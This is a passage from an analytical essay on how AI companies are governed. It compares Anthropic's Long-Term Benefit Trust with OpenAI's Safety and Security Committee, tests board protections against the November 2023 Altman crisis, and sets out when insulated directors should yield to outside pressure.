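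This mattered in practice because the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break most tied votes. If the board had split three to three over releasing a model, Dario Amodei would have decided. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails, so he would have kept his job.

The trust also can't be sure of keeping all four seats, because Anthropic's staff may get a vote on the "designated" director. Staff other than the co-founders hold a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters like this. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers. Mowshowitz probably meant this when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

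### Who can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows as the trust becomes more powerful. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" for an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It could also let shareholders remove trustees who were doing their job.

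In early October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that lets shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way. The prospectus has since described how trustees are appointed. The most important questions about the failsafe are how large the shareholders' majority must be and whether the founders' special voting share counts towards it.

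Suppose, as an invented example, that shareholders need 75% of the general vote to dismantle the trust. If the founders' 50.1% counts, the founders need only about half of the remaining votes, and the trust would depend heavily on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to check. If the 50.1% does not count, they need three-quarters of the ordinary shares, including their own.

The balance of power will change as founders leave. According to KSL, once too few founders remain, their special share will lapse and directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year. The trust's share does not expire, as Lichtenberg notes, so the trust could eventually become the most powerful body at Anthropic.

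### The trust in a repeat of November 2023

A trust like Anthropic's would have added little to the legal protection that OpenAI's directors had in 2023, because no investor could vote them out already. Even with such a trust, employees could have threatened to leave, Microsoft could have offered to hire them, and the employees' planned share sale would have been in doubt.

The trust would have made more difference when the directors gave in. They negotiated their replacements with Altman, who consulted Microsoft about the candidates. At Anthropic, the trustees would choose most of the new directors, and neither the chief executive nor an investor would have a formal say. Trustees might, for example, have insisted on keeping some safety expertise on the board.

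But trustees would have received the same letter, with more than 700 signatures. They could easily have concluded, as Ilya Sutskever did, that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without its staff. Anthropic's arrangement might even strengthen a revolt, because a staff vote on the designated director would have legal force, which the letter at OpenAI lacked.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

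Altman himself sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat through the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano joined in September 2026.

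Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Managers therefore can't end an argument by pointing to a test the model has passed. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, but it is unclear whether that committee can halt a release.

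Every committee member except Kolter and Christiano also sits on the business's board. These members may have to vote to halt a product after hearing, as directors of the business, how much revenue it is expected to bring in.

Altman or his delegate decides on a release first, so the committee has to overturn that decision if it objects. It also depends on the company for most of its information. Delaware's conditions for the restructuring help somewhat by letting the committee's chair attend meetings of the business's board and see the safety information its directors receive.

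Cuts and dismissals inside the company can also leave the committee less informed. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, just before the Hugging Face break-in. It also questions how much a few part-time directors can do. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues wrote to the committee to warn that former coworkers had become afraid to speak. "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else," they said. If those employees keep quiet, the committee will hear mostly what managers choose to report.

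Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders would have seen the same announcement if Kolter had privately warned that the committee would block the model. Confidentiality lets directors raise doubts without embarrassing anyone, but OpenAI could publish how many times each year the committee required a change, without naming the models.

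In 2023 such a committee would have given the board a milder option than firing Altman. The directors suspected that he was misreporting safety reviews, so they could have held back the next model until they had read its review. Few employees would have resigned over a two-week delay. The board already had the legal power to do this, but no routine that made such a request normal. But holding back a model would not have addressed Mira Murati's complaints about how Altman managed people, and the committee would still have relied on the same managers for the facts.

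### Practical protections for directors

Cheaper measures might have helped at least as much as either structure. The table tests six of them against the events of November 2023.

| Protection | What it would have weakened | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lawyers and press staff | The warning that Helen Toner had to resign; Altman's advantage in the news | The staff's threat to leave |
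| Documented investigation before acting | Doubts about the board's grounds | Loyalty to Altman; fear of losing the share sale |
| Succession plan | The fear that nobody else could run OpenAI | Microsoft's job offer |
| Reasons ready to publish | The story of an ideological coup; some early signatures | Support from people who wanted Altman back whatever he had done |
| Direct access to staff and outside evaluators | Reliance on Murati's account | Nearly all the pressure that followed the announcement |
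| Directors without equity or overlapping seats | Directors' own financial interests | Employees' financial interests |

Separate lawyers are most useful if the board hires them before a dispute. In Delaware, a director can usually see the legal advice the board receives, even if it concerns that director. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), a Delaware judge described exceptions, including advice to a committee that the board has openly set up with its own lawyers. But openly setting up a committee to investigate the chief executive warns him, which OpenAI's directors were trying to avoid. A permanent committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers and a budget the chief executive cannot cut, would already exist when a complaint arrived.

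A documented investigation would have exposed the weaknesses in Sutskever's memo before Altman's lawyers could. The board could also have put Altman on paid leave for a few weeks while outside lawyers interviewed witnesses. His allies would still have protested, but undecided employees would have had a reason to wait, and the directors could have reinstated him without losing their own seats.

Hewlett-Packard's board took more care in 2010, when a contractor accused the chief executive, Mark Hurd, of sexual harassment. Lawyers investigated and found no breach of the harassment policy but did find inaccurate expense reports. Hurd resigned, the company explained why, and its finance chief took over the same day. The share price fell sharply and Oracle hired Hurd within about a month, but Hewlett-Packard's staff did not revolt. The board's preparation was probably only part of the reason, since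 Hurd had cut thousands of jobs and was much less popular with employees than Altman was.

A succession plan should not rely on the main witness against the chief executive, as OpenAI's did when the directors chose Murati. An independent director can sometimes take over for a few months instead. D'Angelo, one of OpenAI's independent directors, had run a technology company for years, but he might not have wanted the job and the staff might not have accepted him.

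Better access to staff would have helped the directors long before November. Sutskever testified that he saw Tasha McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and that he had not often dealt with Toner. McCauley had learned of one missing safety review only because an employee mentioned it. Directors could visit regularly without managers present and interview safety researchers who resign. Outside evaluators could send their reports to directors and managers at the same time. But these measures would not have verified most of the complaints about Altman's honesty, because evaluators study models rather than conversations between executives.

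OpenAI's independent directors already held no equity in the company in 2023, which may help explain why they held out longer than Sutskever. But Altman's allies did not need to appeal to the directors' own financial interests, because so many employees had money at stake. Outside investments are now a bigger concern. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, who sits on both of OpenAI's boards, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

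None of the six protections would have stopped a mass departure. A board could make one less likely by arranging employee share sales that go ahead whoever is chief executive, though investors would probably want a lower price in return. It could also ask a partner such as Microsoft to promise not to hire the company's staff as a group after a change of leadership. That promise might be unenforceable, because California law strongly protects workers' freedom to change jobs and antitrust law restricts no-hire agreements between companies.

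### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that an AI company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI's board cautiously hopeful that its structure could be a model for others, but that their experience persuaded them that governments needed to regulate AI companies. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones from competition.

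Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had replaced the former directors, answered in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected their predecessors' account of events and cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of close contact. They agreed that government regulation of AI was important.

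The reply dealt mostly with Altman's conduct and left the argument about structure largely unanswered. Even if Altman had been completely honest with his new board, its directors might have been unable to dismiss a less honest successor whom staff and investors wanted to keep. But Toner and McCauley generalised from one crisis, and the board's mistakes contributed to its defeat. A better prepared board might have shown that self-governance can work.

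Later events partly support Toner and McCauley. The strongest limits on OpenAI's directors today come from conditions that California and Delaware imposed in 2025, and the company had first planned to give the nonprofit much less control. But a regulator who relies on a company's own reports can be misled in the same way as a director, so regulation alone would not fix the problem McCauley described in her 2026 testimony. According to Piedmont Exedra, her "buckets of concerns" about Altman included resistance to oversight and lies.

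### Whether directors should be insulated

Insulated directors can be wrong, and their mistakes last longer if nobody can remove them. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that telling directors to serve all stakeholders mostly makes them less accountable to shareholders, without doing much for anyone else. According to Kahn, critics of Anthropic's structure similarly complain that public shareholders will have little say over its strategy. Those critics are mainly concerned with investors' money, but trustees who misjudge what is good for humanity are also hard to correct, since nobody outside the trust chooses them.

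Staggered boards protect directors from investors by holding their elections in different years, so replacing a majority takes at least two annual elections. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) that companies with staggered boards were worth less than similar companies, though weak companies may also be more likely to protect their directors this way. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over time and found no such harm on average. They found some benefit at companies that depended on research or on long relationships with staff and customers, which describes AI companies fairly well. Both studies measure value to shareholders, however, and a mission like Anthropic's or OpenAI's may require directors to sacrifice some of that value.

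Whether insulation helps depends on how good the board's decisions are and how well pressure separates its mistakes from its sound decisions. Let q be the probability that the board's decision is right, a the chance that pressure overturns a wrong decision, and b the chance that it overturns a right one. A fully insulated board ends up right with probability q. A board exposed to pressure ends up right with probability

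q × (1 − b) + (1 − q) × a

which is higher than q only if

a / b > q / (1 − q)

For a board that is right 70% of the time, outside pressure helps only if it is more than about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a mistake as a sound decision. If pressure overturns half of the board's mistakes, the board ends up right 64% of the time when pressure also overturns 30% of its sound decisions, and 78% of the time when it overturns only 10% of them.

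The formula weights all mistakes equally. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, directors need more protection when they decide to delay than when they decide to release. OpenAI's committee roughly fits this pattern, since it can halt a release but not force one. Anthropic's trust protects its directors equally well whether they are too cautious or too reckless.

### When directors should yield

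Directors can start by asking whether the same people would have objected to a sound decision. Altman's dismissal put a share sale at risk for OpenAI's staff, so many would probably have protested however strong the evidence against him. Their letter was therefore poor evidence about his honesty, though it was a good guide to whether the company would survive. The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra had no obvious reason to want a delay if the model was safe, so their objection was much better evidence of a problem.

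A good argument should also be convincing without the threat attached. Directors can ask critics for their reasons in writing and show them to someone with no stake in the outcome. An independent lawyer would probably have needed less than an hour to reject the claim that Toner would breach her duties by staying on the board. If critics keep changing their reasons but not their demand, the reasons probably aren't what matters to them.

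Many objections may reflect very few independent opinions, as was probably the case with the staff letter of November 2023. The directors would have learned more from an anonymous survey, which could have included separate questions about whether employees trusted Altman, whether they thought the board had acted fairly and whether they would really leave. A board might struggle to organise a survey during such a crisis, but a company that already surveyed its staff regularly could run one within a day.

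Some people have a right to a particular outcome whether or not they persuade the directors. Directors must obey a court order and keep the promises they have made to an attorney general. Shareholders can decide the questions that the law or the company's charter gives them. A right to leave does not include a right to a particular outcome. Microsoft was free to hire OpenAI's staff, and users were free to delete ChatGPT, but that did not entitle either to choose a charity's directors. In the Pentagon dispute, the defence department's right to stop buying from Anthropic did not entitle it to set the company's terms for other customers.

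Pressure that only raises costs can still justify a concession under the earlier rule for holding firm, but directors should concede no more than the threat requires. OpenAI's directors kept D'Angelo on the board and obtained an investigation, but not a promise to publish its findings. They could also have made Altman's return temporary until the investigation ended, if he and the staff had accepted that. Writing down why they conceded and how likely they thought the company was to survive would help their successors judge whether the threat had been real.

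Directors should not concede if doing so would break the law or a binding promise, even if refusing could ruin the company. If they cannot keep refusing, they can ask a court or regulator for help before they resign. For OpenAI's directors, the obvious choice is now California's attorney general, who can sue to enforce his agreement with the company.
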